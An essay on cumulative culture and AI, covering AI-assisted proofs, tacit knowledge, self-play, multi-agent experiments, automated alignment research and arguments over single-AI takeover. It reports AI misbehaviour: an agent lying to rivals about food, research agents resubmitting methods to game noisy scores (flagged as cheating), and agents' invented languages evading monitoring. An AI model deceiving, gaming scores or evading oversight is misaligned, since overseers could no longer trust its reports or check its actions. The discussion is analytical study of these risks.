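1. Start at some very large number, and keep dividing by a prime or a power of a prime until you reach 1. An old formula supplies the odds for each step. It splits ln *n* into one piece for each prime power that divides *n*, and each piece is the logarithm of the prime involved. For example, ln 12 is ln 2 (for dividing by 2) plus ln 2 (for dividing by 4) plus ln 3 (for dividing by 3). From 12, the walk therefore goes to 6 or to 3 with a chance of 28 percent each, and to 4 with a chance of 44 percent.
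2. Every number on the walk divides all the numbers before it. No number in a primitive set divides another, so a walk can land on at most one member of the set. The chances of landing on each of its members therefore add up to at most 1.
3. With suitably chosen starting points, the chance of landing on a particular large number *n* is almost exactly 1/(*n* ln *n*). The total for a primitive set of very large numbers therefore can't be much more than 1, and the possible excess shrinks to nothing as the smallest number in the set grows.

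Nearly every ingredient of the proof was inherited. Erdős and his colleagues had posed the problem and chosen the measure, and number theorists had used the formula since the nineteenth century. Specialists knew the formula well, but they had usually started the way Erdős did in 1935. The new part was the idea of using the formula on this problem, which nobody had thought of. Lichtman said the proof belonged in "The Book," where Erdős imagined that God keeps the most elegant proofs.

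This is like Einstein and his reading group, where several people had access to the same books and one found the right combination of ideas. It suggests that a model can do more than a library. It also shows how much a model gains from having learned many fields, because a specialist in one field may never come across a useful idea from another.

### How far does recombination go?

The Riemann hypothesis is a much larger example. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann proposed a tight limit on how far the number of primes can stray from a simple estimate. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, proved it with the company's Claude model. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) reports that Alpöge guided the search from a simpler setting to one where two ideas might work together, and that he credits Claude with a crucial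 suggestion late in the argument.

The claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis consists of about 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The number theorist Filippo Nuccio remarked that the argument draws on most of the number theory of the past 50 years (cited in Torres, 2026, *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*). Rubinstein's (2026) working guide, *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, derives the hypothesis from one main inequality and two further estimates. The estimates follow from published theorems, so much of the new work seems to be in the inequality.

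The Riemann proof is a poor test of what a model can do alone, because an expert worked with Claude for months. Most of OpenAI's October results came from a single prompt, so they are better evidence of that. The Riemann proof does show that a person and a model working together can go far beyond what either had inherited.

The proof is also causally opaque. Written versions run to more than 250,000 pages, so mathematicians know that it works but can't yet explain why. Manioc cooks similarly know that their recipe works but not why, though unlike the mathematicians, they can't check each step.

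The strongest objection to counting such results as additions to culture is that they are opaque. In *The Industrialization of Noise*, DeMillo and Lipton (2026) argue that a theorem becomes shared knowledge only after people have read it, criticized it and absorbed it into their own work. They describe OpenAI's release as industrial pollution because it uses up the limited attention that this process needs. Similarly, Mendel's work had little effect for 35 years because other scientists had not absorbed it.

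That is a fair point about human culture, but it doesn't show whether the models found anything new. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) expects that if mathematicians understand the new ideas in all 372 papers, they will use them for many other things, some of them practical. He also mentions that people could instead leave both the understanding and the applications to AI models. Whether models can make discoveries is a separate question from whether they can build on each other's.

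The claim that models don't innovate may still hold in a more limited form. In August, Noam Brown of OpenAI said that the company's model was not building new branches of mathematics or posing interesting new conjectures, according to the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge. Mathematicians had posed most of the problems that AI solved in 2026, and had decided over decades which ones were important. Henry Wilton, another of the mathematicians in Proofs and Prompts, calls open problems a resource that the community developed. Solvers can use a list of good problems to see where to look, which is often a large part of a discovery. But most human mathematicians also solve problems that others posed.

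### What text leaves out

Mathematicians write down more of what they know than people in most trades, but they still leave some of it out. In *The fall of the theorem economy*, Bessis (2026) recalls that the best theorem of his career is recorded only as an informal remark at the bottom of the last slide of a talk. He had just founded a company and never found time to write out the proof.

Tacit knowledge is skill that people have not written down or cannot write down. Bessis could have written down his proof, but a potter who feels that the clay is about to collapse might not be able to explain how they can tell. The Hadza bowyers made excellent bows even though they could answer only some questions about how bows work, so a book based on their answers would have left out much of their skill. Written records also overrepresent the knowledge of people who write. One of the main written accounts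 of living on nardoo comes from Wills, who starved on it, not from the women who prepared it every day.

Scientists depend on tacit knowledge too. In the 1970s the sociologist Harry Collins studied laboratories trying to copy a new type of laser. None succeeded using the published papers alone, and all those that succeeded had been in contact with someone who had already built the laser.

Some philosophers and linguists think the problem goes deeper than missing instructions. *Artificial Intelligence and the New Science of Culture* (Guilbeault, Srinivasa Desikan and Evans, 2026) discusses a thought experiment by Emily Bender and Alexander Koller. An octopus taps an undersea cable and learns to imitate the messages between two people on separate islands. A bear then attacks one of the people, who asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks. Bender and Koller argue that the octopus can't give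 useful advice, however many messages it has intercepted, because it has never seen a bear or a stick.

The example is less convincing for a model trained on thousands of accounts of bears, sticks and weapons. The written record describes much of the physical world indirectly, so Lupyan and colleagues expect a learner to recover a lot from it. But a learner that has read how hard to pull a bowstring still has to turn that description into an arm movement.

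Researchers have tested how much this matters by giving novices AI models to help with biology. In a study by Scale AI and SecureBio, novices with AI models did far better on difficult problems at a computer than novices with only the internet. In the summer of 2025, the research organization Active Site ran a randomized trial in a real laboratory. Few novices completed the whole series of tasks, and those with AI models were not significantly more likely to do so than those with only the internet, though they got somewhat further on most of the individual tasks.

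We would expect this contrast if models pass on written knowledge well and manual skill badly. But the trial measured only what AI added to the protocols and videos already on the internet. It used models from mid-2025, and newer ones may be better at spotting a novice's mistakes. It also tested inexperienced people following advice, not what a model could do with trained technicians or good robots.

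### Learning by practice

Developers now train models on images, sound and video as well as text, which lets the models learn from some things that people rarely put into words. A video can show how a cook holds a knife, for example, but not how firmly the cook presses. Guilbeault and colleagues note evidence that models combine these sources differently from people, who learn about the world with their bodies.

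In reinforcement learning, the model tries a task many times, a program or a person scores each attempt, and training strengthens whatever led to the better scores. This adds individual learning to social learning. It suits mathematics and programming especially well, because a computer can check a proof or run a program without a person judging the result. A model trained this way can learn methods that nobody demonstrated to it.

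With good enough feedback, a system may not need to inherit anything from human players. In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned Go from the rules alone by playing against itself. Within days it was stronger than the version of AlphaGo that had beaten one of the world's best players, even though people had been accumulating Go knowledge for more than two thousand years. AlphaGo Zero is an exception to the cultural account, but it had a kind of feedback that was unavailable on King William Island. Go has fixed rules, and a computer can play millions of games and determine with certainty who won each one.

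Robots have to practice under conditions closer to the explorers'. Developers collect data by having people steer robot arms through tasks such as folding clothes, and by letting robots practice in simulations. There is far less of this data than text, because people have been writing for thousands of years and recording robot movements for only a few decades. Simulations are faster than real practice but never match the world exactly, especially for soft or slippery things. In 2025 Farrell and colleagues named robotics as a field where AI systems do try to find things out for themselves, but thought these systems were still very far from human abilities.

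What a model can learn by practice depends heavily on how soon it finds out whether it was right. A program can check a short proof in seconds. Someone growing protein crystals may have to wait weeks to see whether a change helped, and an AI system controlling the same equipment would have to wait for the crystals too.

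## Can AI systems accumulate knowledge on their own?

AlphaGo Zero learned Go without human games, but it used a learning method that computer scientists had developed over decades. *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* (Silver et al., 2017) describes how it trained by playing against itself, starting from random moves. For each position, its neural network rates the possible moves and estimates who will win. A search uses these estimates to look further ahead, and usually finds better moves than the network would have chosen alone. Training then adjusts the network to predict the moves the search chose and who actually won. A better network makes the next search stronger, so each round starts from the level the last one reached.

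After about five million games, the program beat the earlier AlphaGo 100 games to none. Beheim reports that its Elo rating, the standard measure of playing strength, reached 5,185, while no human has exceeded 3,900. By the usual formula, a player rated 3,900 would win about one game in 1,600 against it.

Exact rules, instant results and games that take very little computing to play made this possible. Five million games is about 42 times the number in Beheim's records of four centuries of human play. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) extended the method to two other games with the same advantages. A manioc cook has none of these advantages, since the recipe's effects take years to appear and nobody has an exact simulation of a human body.

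### What people learned from the machines

AlphaGo Zero never saw a human game, so its play can be used to check human tradition. If players had spent centuries refining poor openings, the program should open very differently. Beheim found that modern Go programs open much as human professionals do. In chess, the program AlphaZero also came to favor many of the first moves that people already preferred, in roughly the same proportions.

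Beheim also measured how much the mix of openings in games between humans changed from year to year. The change spiked in 2018, two years after AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol, and soon fell back to its earlier level. No new family of openings appeared. Japanese professionals had changed opening play far more in the early 1930s, when they gave up styles that had lasted for generations. But Beheim cites research by Minkyu Shin and colleagues showing that people played more new moves, and better ones, between 2018 and 2021. Players seem to have adopted many small improvements from the programs without changing their basic approach.

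This is a real but limited success for human culture. Beheim's main measure covers only the first two moves of a game that can last hundreds, and players have studied the opening together for longer than any other part. People now start the game much as the programs do and still lose almost every time, so most of the programs' advantage must come from later moves. Beheim adds that AlphaGo's style would have seemed revolutionary in 1916, so human players had caught up with it in the opening only fairly recently.

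### Learners that watch earlier learners

AlphaGo Zero improved as a single learner. *Artificial Generational Intelligence* (Cook, Lu and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a chain of learners does better than one learner with the same total experience. In one task, the learners had to find a hidden sequence of digits, gaining a point for each correct guess and losing one for each mistake. In another, they had to visit goals on a small grid in the right order while seeing only a few squares ahead. Each new learner could watch the best member of the previous generation, but less and less often, until it had to act alone. It was rewarded only for doing the task well, not for imitating.

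The chains outperformed the single learners. On the digit task, learners that had watched one earlier generation did better than a single learner that trained for as long as five generations. The single learner had got stuck early on a mediocre strategy. A new learner started with a blank network, so it could pick up its predecessor's good behavior without inheriting the predecessor's fixed habits. Erasing part of a learner's network during training also helped, and combining the two methods worked best. This result suggests that having to learn everything again in each generation has benefits as well as drawbacks for humans.

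In some of the experiments, learners first practiced with a demonstrator that knew the answer, and Cook and colleagues varied how often it made mistakes. Learners that had practiced with a nearly perfect demonstrator later accumulated less, apparently because they relied on it too much and explored too little. Learners whose demonstrator was too erratic never learned to use examples. This fits Boyd and colleagues' argument that copying helps a population only when its members also find things out for themselves. However, the tasks were tiny, and a program picked the best member of each generation for the others to watch. On a route-planning task, later generations improved much less than the first few.

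### A population that writes notes

Language models can pass on much more than a demonstration. *TerraLingua* (2026) describes an experiment in which 20 agents, all running on the same fairly small language model, live on a 50-by-50 grid. Each agent uses energy at every step and regains it by eating. It dies when its energy runs out or after 100 steps. It can talk to its neighbors, give them energy, steal theirs, and produce offspring.

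The model behind the agents never changes, and each agent has only a short memory, so what an agent learns outlives it only if others remember its messages or it writes something down. Agents can leave notes on the grid, and other agents can read, edit, carry off or destroy them. Afterward, Claude models read the logs and judged which notes had built on earlier ones.

The researchers compared eight versions of this world, with five runs of each and a limit of 3,000 steps. The table gives averages for six of the versions.

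| Version | Steps before the population died out or the run ended | Notes per agent |
|---|---|---|
| Standard: scarce food, view of the current step only | 1,671 | 5.3 |
| No guidance beyond the physical rules | 1,590 | 2.3 |
| Instructions to be creative | 108 | 9.6 |
| View of the last 20 steps | 755 | 2.8 |
| Plentiful food and view of the last 20 steps | 419 | 3.7 |
| Notes that no agent could read | 2,251 | 3.3 |

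Agents told to be creative wrote a great deal, neglected to eat or reproduce, and died out. Agents given no guidance survived but wrote little. When nobody could read the notes, the populations lasted longest and wrote a great many notes, but few built on earlier ones. The standard version produced the longest chains of notes that built on earlier ones. One chain began with notes about first meetings, moved on to proposals for cooperation and then a formal protocol for sharing energy, and ended in a master plan that also drew on other agents' maps of the food.

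*TerraLingua* concludes that scale, intelligence and creativity alone do not produce accumulation. A population also has to survive, keep records that its members can read, and avoid overloading them with information. The experiment supports this conclusion well for creativity and fairly well for scale, since a huge number of unreadable notes produced no accumulation. It provides little evidence about intelligence, because every version tested used the same model. The closest test was the longer view of the past, which made things worse, but a small model may have been unable to handle so much text.

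It is also doubtful that the agents accumulated anything useful. The populations that could not read notes outlived all the others, perhaps because they had less to think about, so the notes did not clearly help agents survive. Only about 0.4 percent of the notes in the standard version scored medium or high for novelty. Lines of descent in the standard version were on average less than twice as long as those in the version with plentiful food, although its populations lasted four times as long. Some notes were lies. One agent warned that there was little food to the south, hoping that the others would stay out of its way. A single language model could probably have written the master plan in one attempt, so the plan does not meet the strict definition of cumulative culture.

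*GlossoGen* (2026) reports a result closer to that definition. Groups of language-model agents invented new languages and passed some of them to new agents that could not have constructed them alone. Here the agents invented the behavior themselves, whereas humans invented it in the similar experiments with bumblebees and chimpanzees. This shows that AI agents can take a first step toward cumulative culture, though not that they can keep adding to it for many generations. The study also warns that people may be unable to monitor agents that talk in their own language.

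### Skill libraries and research teams

Agents that do practical work face much the same constraint as those on the grid. Developers usually leave a model unchanged between training runs, so an agent has to save what it learns on the job in files. Voyager, an early example that Guanzhi Wang and colleagues described in 2023, played the game Minecraft. It wrote a short program for each new skill, tested it in the game, and stored it in a library if it worked. Later programs could use earlier ones. Another agent did better when it could use Voyager's library.

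Teams of AI researchers are a more demanding test. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, had Claude agents look for ways to train ten kinds of bad behavior out of small language models, including deception and sycophancy, which means agreeing with users when they are wrong. Five agents worked on each problem for up to 48 hours. The work went in rounds:

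1. The agent reads a shared survey of published research and a ranking of everything the team has tried.
2. It proposes a training method and writes a short paper about it, before seeing any results.
3. A monitor checks the code for cheating. If the code passes, the agent trains the small model for about 30 minutes.
4. A separate program scores the trained model, and the result goes to a shared forum together with the code.

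Every round starts with a fresh session, so an agent's only information about its earlier work comes from a file of notes. In effect, each round is a new generation that inherits the team's records.

The best methods reduced all ten kinds of bad behavior and still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. For deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85 percent of the gap between the original model and a perfect score, while human researchers closed 20 percent. The agents had an advantage in this comparison, since each team could pick the best of roughly 150 attempts. The 28 human researchers had up to eight hours to develop an idea and could not revise it after seeing the results. Still, the teams of agents took only about six hours on average to beat the best human idea.

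Chen and colleagues also used the sycophancy problem to measure how much the shared records helped. Without the forum, the agents closed 17 percent of the gap instead of 23. Without the survey of published research, they closed 21 percent instead of 29. Each figure comes from a single run, so the differences could partly be luck. If they are real, agents benefit from each other's findings, and at least as much from existing human research. But starting the agents from a particular researcher's idea made no difference.

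Shared records can also preserve mistakes. The monitors flagged 39 of the 1,601 methods as cheating. In most cases, an agent had resubmitted an unchanged method because random variation might raise its score. Agents that copy whatever ranks highest will sometimes copy a method that scored well by luck, just as the nephew in the earlier example copied useless features of his uncle's bow.

An earlier project shows that findings may also be hard to transfer. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had nine Claude agents work on how to train a strong model using only the unreliable judgments of a weaker one. On a scale where 0 means no better than the weak model and 1 means as good as training on correct answers, two human researchers had reached 0.23 after seven days of adjusting known methods. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, for about $18,000. But one of their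 best methods brought no clear improvement on a much larger commercial model, and another worked for checking mathematics but not computer code. Some of what the agents had learned was evidently specific to the data and models they practiced on.

Both projects chose problems that a program could score. The agents therefore had some of AlphaGo Zero's advantages, although each trial took half an hour or more and the scores were imperfect. Chen and colleagues expect slower progress on problems that appear only after an AI system has worked for days, because each trial would take much longer.

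### What exact copying changes

Patel argued to Henrich that AI systems could be far better at culture than people, because developers can copy them exactly and the systems could share knowledge much faster than people can talk. Patel gave the example of a very effective company, which nobody knows how to reproduce because nobody can say which of its habits matter. If all its staff were AI systems, its owner could copy the whole company a thousand times and have each copy work on a different problem.

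In Henrich's formula, skill changes each generation by −α + β(0.577 + ln *N*), where α is the typical beginner's shortfall, β is the variation among copies and *N* is the population size. With exact copying, α and β are both zero, so skill doesn't change, however large the population is. Even a tiny, isolated population would never lose a skill the way the Tasmanians may have done, but no population would improve its skills unless its members also looked for improvements.

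Henrich told Patel AI has great potential to expand the collective brain, but he also raised several worries. Many innovations began as copying errors that turned out better than the original. Others came from chance meetings. Silicon Valley companies, for example, cite each other's patents more often when their employees go to the same coffee shops. He also thought copying could be too faithful, since a company preserved exactly might no longer suit the world ten years later. He granted that keeping many versions could solve this, and said he had no strong opinions about how such AI societies would turn out.

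The worry about errors seems the least serious. An AI system can try random changes on one copy and keep the original, so a failed experiment doesn't destroy any inherited skill. AlphaGo Zero began with random moves and kept what worked. A person who miscopies a bow may improve it by accident. A program can introduce such changes deliberately, millions of times if testing the results takes little time and computation.

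### How uniform do AI populations become?

Uniformity is a more serious worry. Wen and colleagues sorted their agents' ideas into 11 families and tracked how evenly the agents spread across them. Agents that chose their own starting points soon crowded into a few families. When the researchers gave each agent a different starting direction, the team's ideas stayed varied, and the team improved faster and reached a better final result. This resembles the experiments in which partly connected groups of people made more discoveries than fully connected ones. *TerraLingua* cites evidence that groups of language models also innovate most when only partly connected.

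Chen and colleagues found that their agents' methods were even more uniform, but that this did less harm. For sycophancy, 98 percent of the methods took the same basic approach, which was already prominent in published research. Yet more varied teams did not do better, and giving five agents five different human ideas did not help. The agents may have lost little by converging on the published approach because it was already good. Wen and colleagues' problem had no good known solution, and searching widely was more useful there.

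Chen and colleagues also tried to force variety by accepting only methods that a language model judged to be novel. The winning methods became more novel than the human ideas. In open-ended tests of the trained models, the novel method did much better against power-seeking but worse against sycophancy. Developers can evidently make AI teams more varied, but they then have to find out which of the unusual ideas work.

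Training models on text that other models wrote can reduce variety further. Suppose one in a thousand of the texts a model writes contains some rare fact, and a new model learns from a thousand of those texts. The chance that none of them contains the fact is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37 percent. In that case, neither the new model nor the models that learn from it will learn the fact. Ilia Shumailov and colleagues showed in 2024 that repeated training of this kind first loses the rare material and eventually produces nonsense, as when a passage about medieval architecture ended up as a list of jackrabbits.

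This is much like a small population losing its rarest skills, except that a computer can store the original texts indefinitely. Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues found in the same year that models avoid the collapse if developers keep the human texts and add the new ones to them. Checking the new texts also helps. For example, a computer can reject wrong proofs before they are used to train the next model. The danger is therefore greatest in subjects where nobody can easily tell good answers from bad ones.

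### Shocks from outside

Henrich's remaining worry was that an AI society might be too sheltered. Wars, epidemics, bad harvests and economic crises keep confronting people with new problems and show them which habits no longer work. TerraLingua offers slight support for this, because agents with plentiful food fought more and built less on each other's notes. But those agents also had the longer view of the past, which did harm even when food was scarce, so plentiful food may not explain the difference.

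How much outside feedback an AI population gets depends on what it does. Agents that only discuss each other's writing may never discover a mistake they all share. The research teams received an outside score after every experiment, and agents that write software for customers find out when the software fails.

Social institutions are the hardest area for AI systems to learn about on their own. In the interview with Patel, Henrich credited the medieval Church with breaking up Europe's extended families into small households, which changed how societies worked. He doubted that an AI system would have thought of this, since nobody planned it and the effects took centuries to appear. AI agents could test thousands of marriage rules in a simulated society in an afternoon, but it would still take generations to find out whether real families would respond the same way.

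## Does the cultural account count against takeover by a single AI?

AI agents can build up knowledge as a group, at least where something outside the group keeps checking their results. But many warnings about AI concern a single superhuman system that takes over, meaning that it gains control of the world against people's wishes. Several writers think the history of human culture makes this less likely. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

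1. Humans gained power over other species mainly through cumulative culture, not because individual humans reason much better than other apes.
2. A superhuman AI would be ahead of people in individual cognition.
3. If individual cognition did little to make humans powerful, it would probably do little to make an AI powerful.
4. So a superhuman AI would not necessarily gain power over people, however well it reasons.

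### The Martian model

The philosopher Neil Levy gives the fullest version of this argument in *The Earthling's Secret Weapon* (2016). He expects machines to become much more intelligent than people, probably this century, but doubts that this alone would put people at the machines' mercy, as gorillas are now at the mercy of humans. He thinks human intelligence, meaning the problem-solving power that people get from their brains alone, is not very much greater than a gorilla's or a baboon's.

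Levy thinks most people find this hard to believe because they are thinking of what he calls the Martian model. The name comes from the film *The Martian*, in which an astronaut stranded on Mars survives by reasoning through one problem after another. Levy regards Pinker's cognitive niche as the scholarly form of the same idea. He adds that real science owes its success more to how scientists divide up the work than to lone problem-solvers. The film supports him to some extent, since its hero is a trained botanist with NASA's equipment and would have died quickly without either.

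Levy relies on familiar evidence, including Arctic clothing, Franklin's crews, and the doubtful story that Burke and Wills left out a step in preparing nardoo. He also cites an experiment in which someone raked in sweets with the rake's tines down, so that many slipped through the gaps. Chimpanzees turned the rake over, while children tended to copy the poor technique. Levy infers that humans have generally done better by learning the local way of doing things than by trying to improve on it.

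This evidence supports the claim that human intelligence is not enough, but it does not support the comparison with gorillas. Preschoolers working alone did far better on the three-stage puzzle box than chimpanzees in groups, and apes raised in human homes never came close to human abilities.

*The intelligence explosion revisited* (Jebari and Lundborg, 2018) draws a similar distinction between intelligence, the cognitive capacity of an individual, and "techne," a more general ability to solve problems, for instance with tools. In *Better without AI*, David Chapman argues that humans were no more powerful than chimpanzees for hundreds of thousands of years, and that the industrial revolution almost certainly did not come from a rise in innate intelligence. He is surely right about the industrial revolution, but he underrates foragers, who spread over most of the globe while chimpanzees never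 left Africa.

### What Levy concedes

Levy limits his own argument by noting that competitors need not rely on the same strengths, since humans can outcompete birds without learning to fly. Machines might therefore dominate people through intelligence even if people never dominated anything that way.

An AI might also not need some of what culture provides for people. People tend to look for evidence that supports what they already believe, which psychologists call confirmation bias. A scientist who favors one theory will be bad at finding its faults, but a rival who favors another will look for them, so the two do better together than either would alone. An AI without this bias would have less need for rivals to find the faults in its theories.

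Levy has two answers. First, some shortcuts in thinking are unavoidable, because almost anything could be relevant to a question. Someone choosing a restaurant could consider the price, the weather, the day of the week and countless other things, and a faster processor still couldn't consider them all. Second, someone who stubbornly defends a theory may explore it more thoroughly than a neutral judge would, so an engineer who removed this bias might remove something useful.

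Levy also concedes that an AI's greater intelligence would be decisive if the AI could stop the world from changing. Copying is most useful when the world changes too fast for genes to keep up but slowly enough for old solutions to keep working. If the world stopped changing, people would gain little from developing their culture further, and the AI could learn the existing culture from books and newspapers. Levy considers this scenario highly unlikely, because an AI would already need enormous power to bring it about. He adds that text may not capture everything in a culture, in which case the AI would also need a suitable body.

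But the AI doesn't need a static world for this, because if it can learn from existing books, it can also learn from new ones. Levy considers this case in an endnote and replies that the AI would still depend on people to keep producing new culture.

Levy's largest concession is that AIs could, in principle, develop a cumulative culture of their own. They might choose more wisely whom to copy, or test new practices in simulations, and each advance could speed up the next. The original objection then applies only to an AI that relies on reasoning alone, so he needs another reason for optimism.

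### Would an AI have reason to keep people around?

Levy's other reason is diversity. Groups with varied opinions and assumptions explore more possibilities, while like-minded groups tend to become more extreme in the views they already held. Levy thinks AIs may find it more efficient to use the variety that already exists among people than to simulate a range of views. If so, they would have a reason to let people live, and live well enough to keep investigating questions that interest the AIs. People would benefit from the AIs' discoveries too, because innovations often spread even between hostile groups. Levy hopes this would let people keep up without enhancing their brains.

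Research on AI teams gives this some support, since agents left to themselves often settle on the same few approaches. But researchers made one team's approaches more varied just by giving each agent a different starting direction, which takes far less effort than maintaining a human scientific community.

A reason to preserve human variety is not a reason to preserve eight billion people or let them run their own affairs. Plant breeders, for example, value the variety in old kinds of wheat, but they keep much of it as seeds in freezers. And an AI would have reason to seek human opinions only while they added something. People working without AI accounted for only a few of the leading mathematical problems solved in 2026. Mathematicians had posed most of these problems, but an AI might learn to pose good ones too.

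Levy says that people will be more useful to AIs if they don't fall too far behind, and admits that AIs might simulate diversity well enough to do without people. He offers the argument as a reason to hesitate before predicting disaster. His argument gives an AI a rather weak motive for restraint, which would weaken further as the AI improved.

### What can we learn from human geniuses?

François Chollet, the software engineer who created the Keras tools for building neural networks, put the objection more forcefully in his 2017 essay *The impossibility of intelligence explosion*. An intelligence explosion is a rapid rise in AI ability as AI systems design better AI systems. Chollet wrote that a smart human "raised in the jungle is but a hairless ape." He argued that if a superhuman brain could achieve extraordinary things in the modern world, people with exceptionally high IQs would already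 have extraordinary power, and they don't. In his view, most human problem-solving ability is in books, computers and institutions rather than in brains.

Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a prominent advocate of the view that superhuman AI would be extremely dangerous, answered Chollet point by point in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). He argues that human geniuses tell us little about superhuman AI, because all humans have nearly the same brain. Suppose a new mental ability needed ten genes, and half of the population carried each one. Only about one person in a thousand would have all ten, which is too few for natural selection to favor the combination much. Complex abilities therefore either spread to a whole species or hardly develop. Einstein's brain was not 100 times larger than other people's, and it did not run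 10,000 times faster.

On this reasoning, inferring the limits of AI from the smartest humans is like inferring from the smartest chimpanzees that nobody can walk on the moon. The argument is sound, and it also applies to the record of multiple discoveries, which shows only that people of similar ability can make the same discovery independently.

Another of Yudkowsky's examples is less convincing, because it fits the cultural account better than his own. He says that someone in 1517 who saw the design for an air conditioner could not have recognized it as a way to cool a house, because nobody yet knew how the temperature of a gas depends on its pressure. He uses this to illustrate how a more capable mind might find solutions that people couldn't understand even if they saw them. But people in 1517 had the same brains as people today and lacked only the knowledge.

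Yudkowsky also mentions a chess game in which Garry Kasparov, then the world's best player, beat thousands of people who discussed their moves online and were led by four chess masters. He takes this as a sign that human brains combine inefficiently because speech is a slow connection. However, Kasparov's opponents had to agree on one move at a time, whereas a civilization can try thousands of things at once and keep what works. Kasparov had also learned from centuries of earlier play.

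### Culture needs minds that can carry it

Chimpanzees live near humans in zoos, laboratories and sometimes homes, and they still don't take part in human culture. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares emphasize this in *Is "human-level intelligence" a meaningful concept?*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They point out that chimpanzees don't write scientific papers at all, not even ones that fail to replicate. At some point human ancestors crossed a threshold that let them build a civilization, and Yudkowsky and Soares use "human-level intelligence" to mean whatever lies beyond it.

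The cultural school can reply that the threshold was in social learning. That may be right, but it matters less than it seems to, because learning from others is also something brains do, and it partly depends on the same abilities as reasoning. In *Is “general intelligence” a meaningful concept?*, Yudkowsky and Soares suggest judging a mind by how much it can learn, not how much it knows. They compare two newcomers to a town. Alice memorizes the route to each place she needs, while Beth studies a map. Alice may be faster on her usual routes, but Beth can go anywhere and could help design the streets of another town. Someone who copies a practice without knowing why it works is like Alice, and an AI that worked out why would be like Beth.

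Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026) take the opposite view in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, arguing that earlier leaps in intelligence came from new forms of social organization, not from upgrades to individual brains. In their example, a Sumerian scribe kept the accounts of a grain system without understanding what it did for the wider economy, so the system was more intelligent than he was. That seems true, but the system would not have worked with chimpanzees as scribes. An organization can achieve things that none of its members understand and still depend on how capable its members are.

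Children who grow up without human company are a harder case for Yudkowsky. Chollet cited them as evidence that intelligence comes from culture, because they fail to develop human abilities. Yudkowsky replies that the part of the brain that handles sight doesn't develop properly without light, but that doesn't mean light contains the instructions for seeing. Light was always present as the brain evolved, so the brain could come to need it for normal development, and it could come to need company in the same way. The comparison answers Chollet's inference but leaves open how much company contributes to intelligence.

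### An AI can start from the record

The second step of the objection assumes that an AI has only its own intelligence to draw on. That was a reasonable assumption in 2016, but language models have since acquired a great deal of human culture in training. *What General Intelligence Requires* (2026) restates the cultural view as a requirement that a system be able to inherit, reinterpret and extend earlier knowledge, without which it lacks part of what makes human civilization intelligent. Language models seem to meet this requirement at least in mathematics, so it counts more against an isolated reasoning machine than against the systems developers build.

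An AI also avoids a problem that human ancestors faced. In *The Secret of Our Success*, Henrich explains that a larger brain is worth the energy it uses only if there is plenty of useful knowledge to learn, but a species needs large brains to accumulate that knowledge. Henrich speculates that living on the ground helped our ancestors overcome this problem by freeing their hands, letting them find tools that others had left behind, and pushing them into larger groups for protection against predators. He thinks pair bonds then gave children more relatives to learn from. An AI doesn't need such luck, because its makers already have the knowledge and the computers to store it.

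Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, questions whether AI has to develop the way humans did. He points out that in the mathematical model behind the cultural brain hypothesis, animals need to learn from others because large brains are hard to sustain and lives are short. An AI doesn't have to age and die, and he expects the cost of a larger model to rise only in proportion to its size, whereas a brain becomes disproportionately harder to sustain as it grows. In principle, then, a developer might do better to build a system that learns entirely on its own. In practice, Shah still expects AI systems to learn from people, because that lets them use what people have already discovered.

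The record leaves out some skills, such as laboratory technique and the sense of how hard to pull a bowstring. These gaps may slow an AI down, but it can hire people who have the skills or watch them work, so the gaps are a much smaller handicap than the one Franklin's crews had.

### Can one system do the work of a civilization?

Besides storing knowledge, the members of a civilization correct each other's mistakes, try different approaches and divide up the work. *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* (2026) presents evidence that some of this can happen inside a single language model. Reasoning models write out a long chain of thought before they answer. In models such as DeepSeek-R1, this text often reads like people with different personalities and expertise questioning and correcting one another.

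The discussion seems to help. When researchers rewarded models only for correct answers, the models became more conversational. Models first trained on examples written as conversations then improved faster than models first trained on monologues.

Evans and colleagues conclude that intelligence is fundamentally social and that the next leap will come from a society of people and AI agents, not from one giant mind. They warn that fear of a single superhuman AI leads to policies against something that may never exist. But their evidence can support the opposite conclusion, because a model that can hold a useful debate with itself needs other minds less than a person does. However, all sides of the debate come from the same training, so they probably share many blind spots, and the debate may catch careless errors better than mistaken assumptions.

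A system can also run many copies of itself. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) describes how similar copies could share their learning directly. Copies doing different tasks can average the adjustments that training makes to each of them, so each learns from the experience of all the others. People can't share learning this way. A surgeon can describe an operation to a colleague, but can't pass on the changes that performing it made in her own brain. The paper also describes possible collectives of very many similar agents that constantly share knowledge.

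Some people would call such a collective a civilization of AIs instead of a single AI. Yudkowsky doesn't think the label matters, because a hundred agents that pursue the same goals and coordinate well would have the same consequences for everyone else as one agent. He seems right about the danger, but the cultural school is partly right too, since a single AI that could take over would need many of the features of a society, including division of labor and some variety.

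### How much would a lone learner give up?

Henrich's formula roughly estimates what an AI would lose by working as a single learner. The term that raises skill is β(0.577 + ln *N*), where β is how widely results vary and *N* is the number of learners. The gain is about 23.4β for 8 billion people, where ln *N* is about 22.8, but only 0.577β for one learner, where ln *N* is zero.

| Learners | Gain per generation | β needed to match 8 billion people |
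|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6β | about 40 times as large |
| 1,000 | 7.5β | 3.1 times as large |
| 1 million | 14.4β | 1.6 times as large |
| 8 billion | 23.4β | the same |

A lone learner would thus need about 40 times humanity's β to match humanity's gain. That is a large disadvantage, but much smaller than a ratio of 8 billion to one might suggest. A thousand copies of the learner would eliminate most of it, provided their results varied as much as people's do. Also, 8 billion people never all learn one skill from each other, and against a field of 10,000 specialists, the lone learner would need about 17 times their β.

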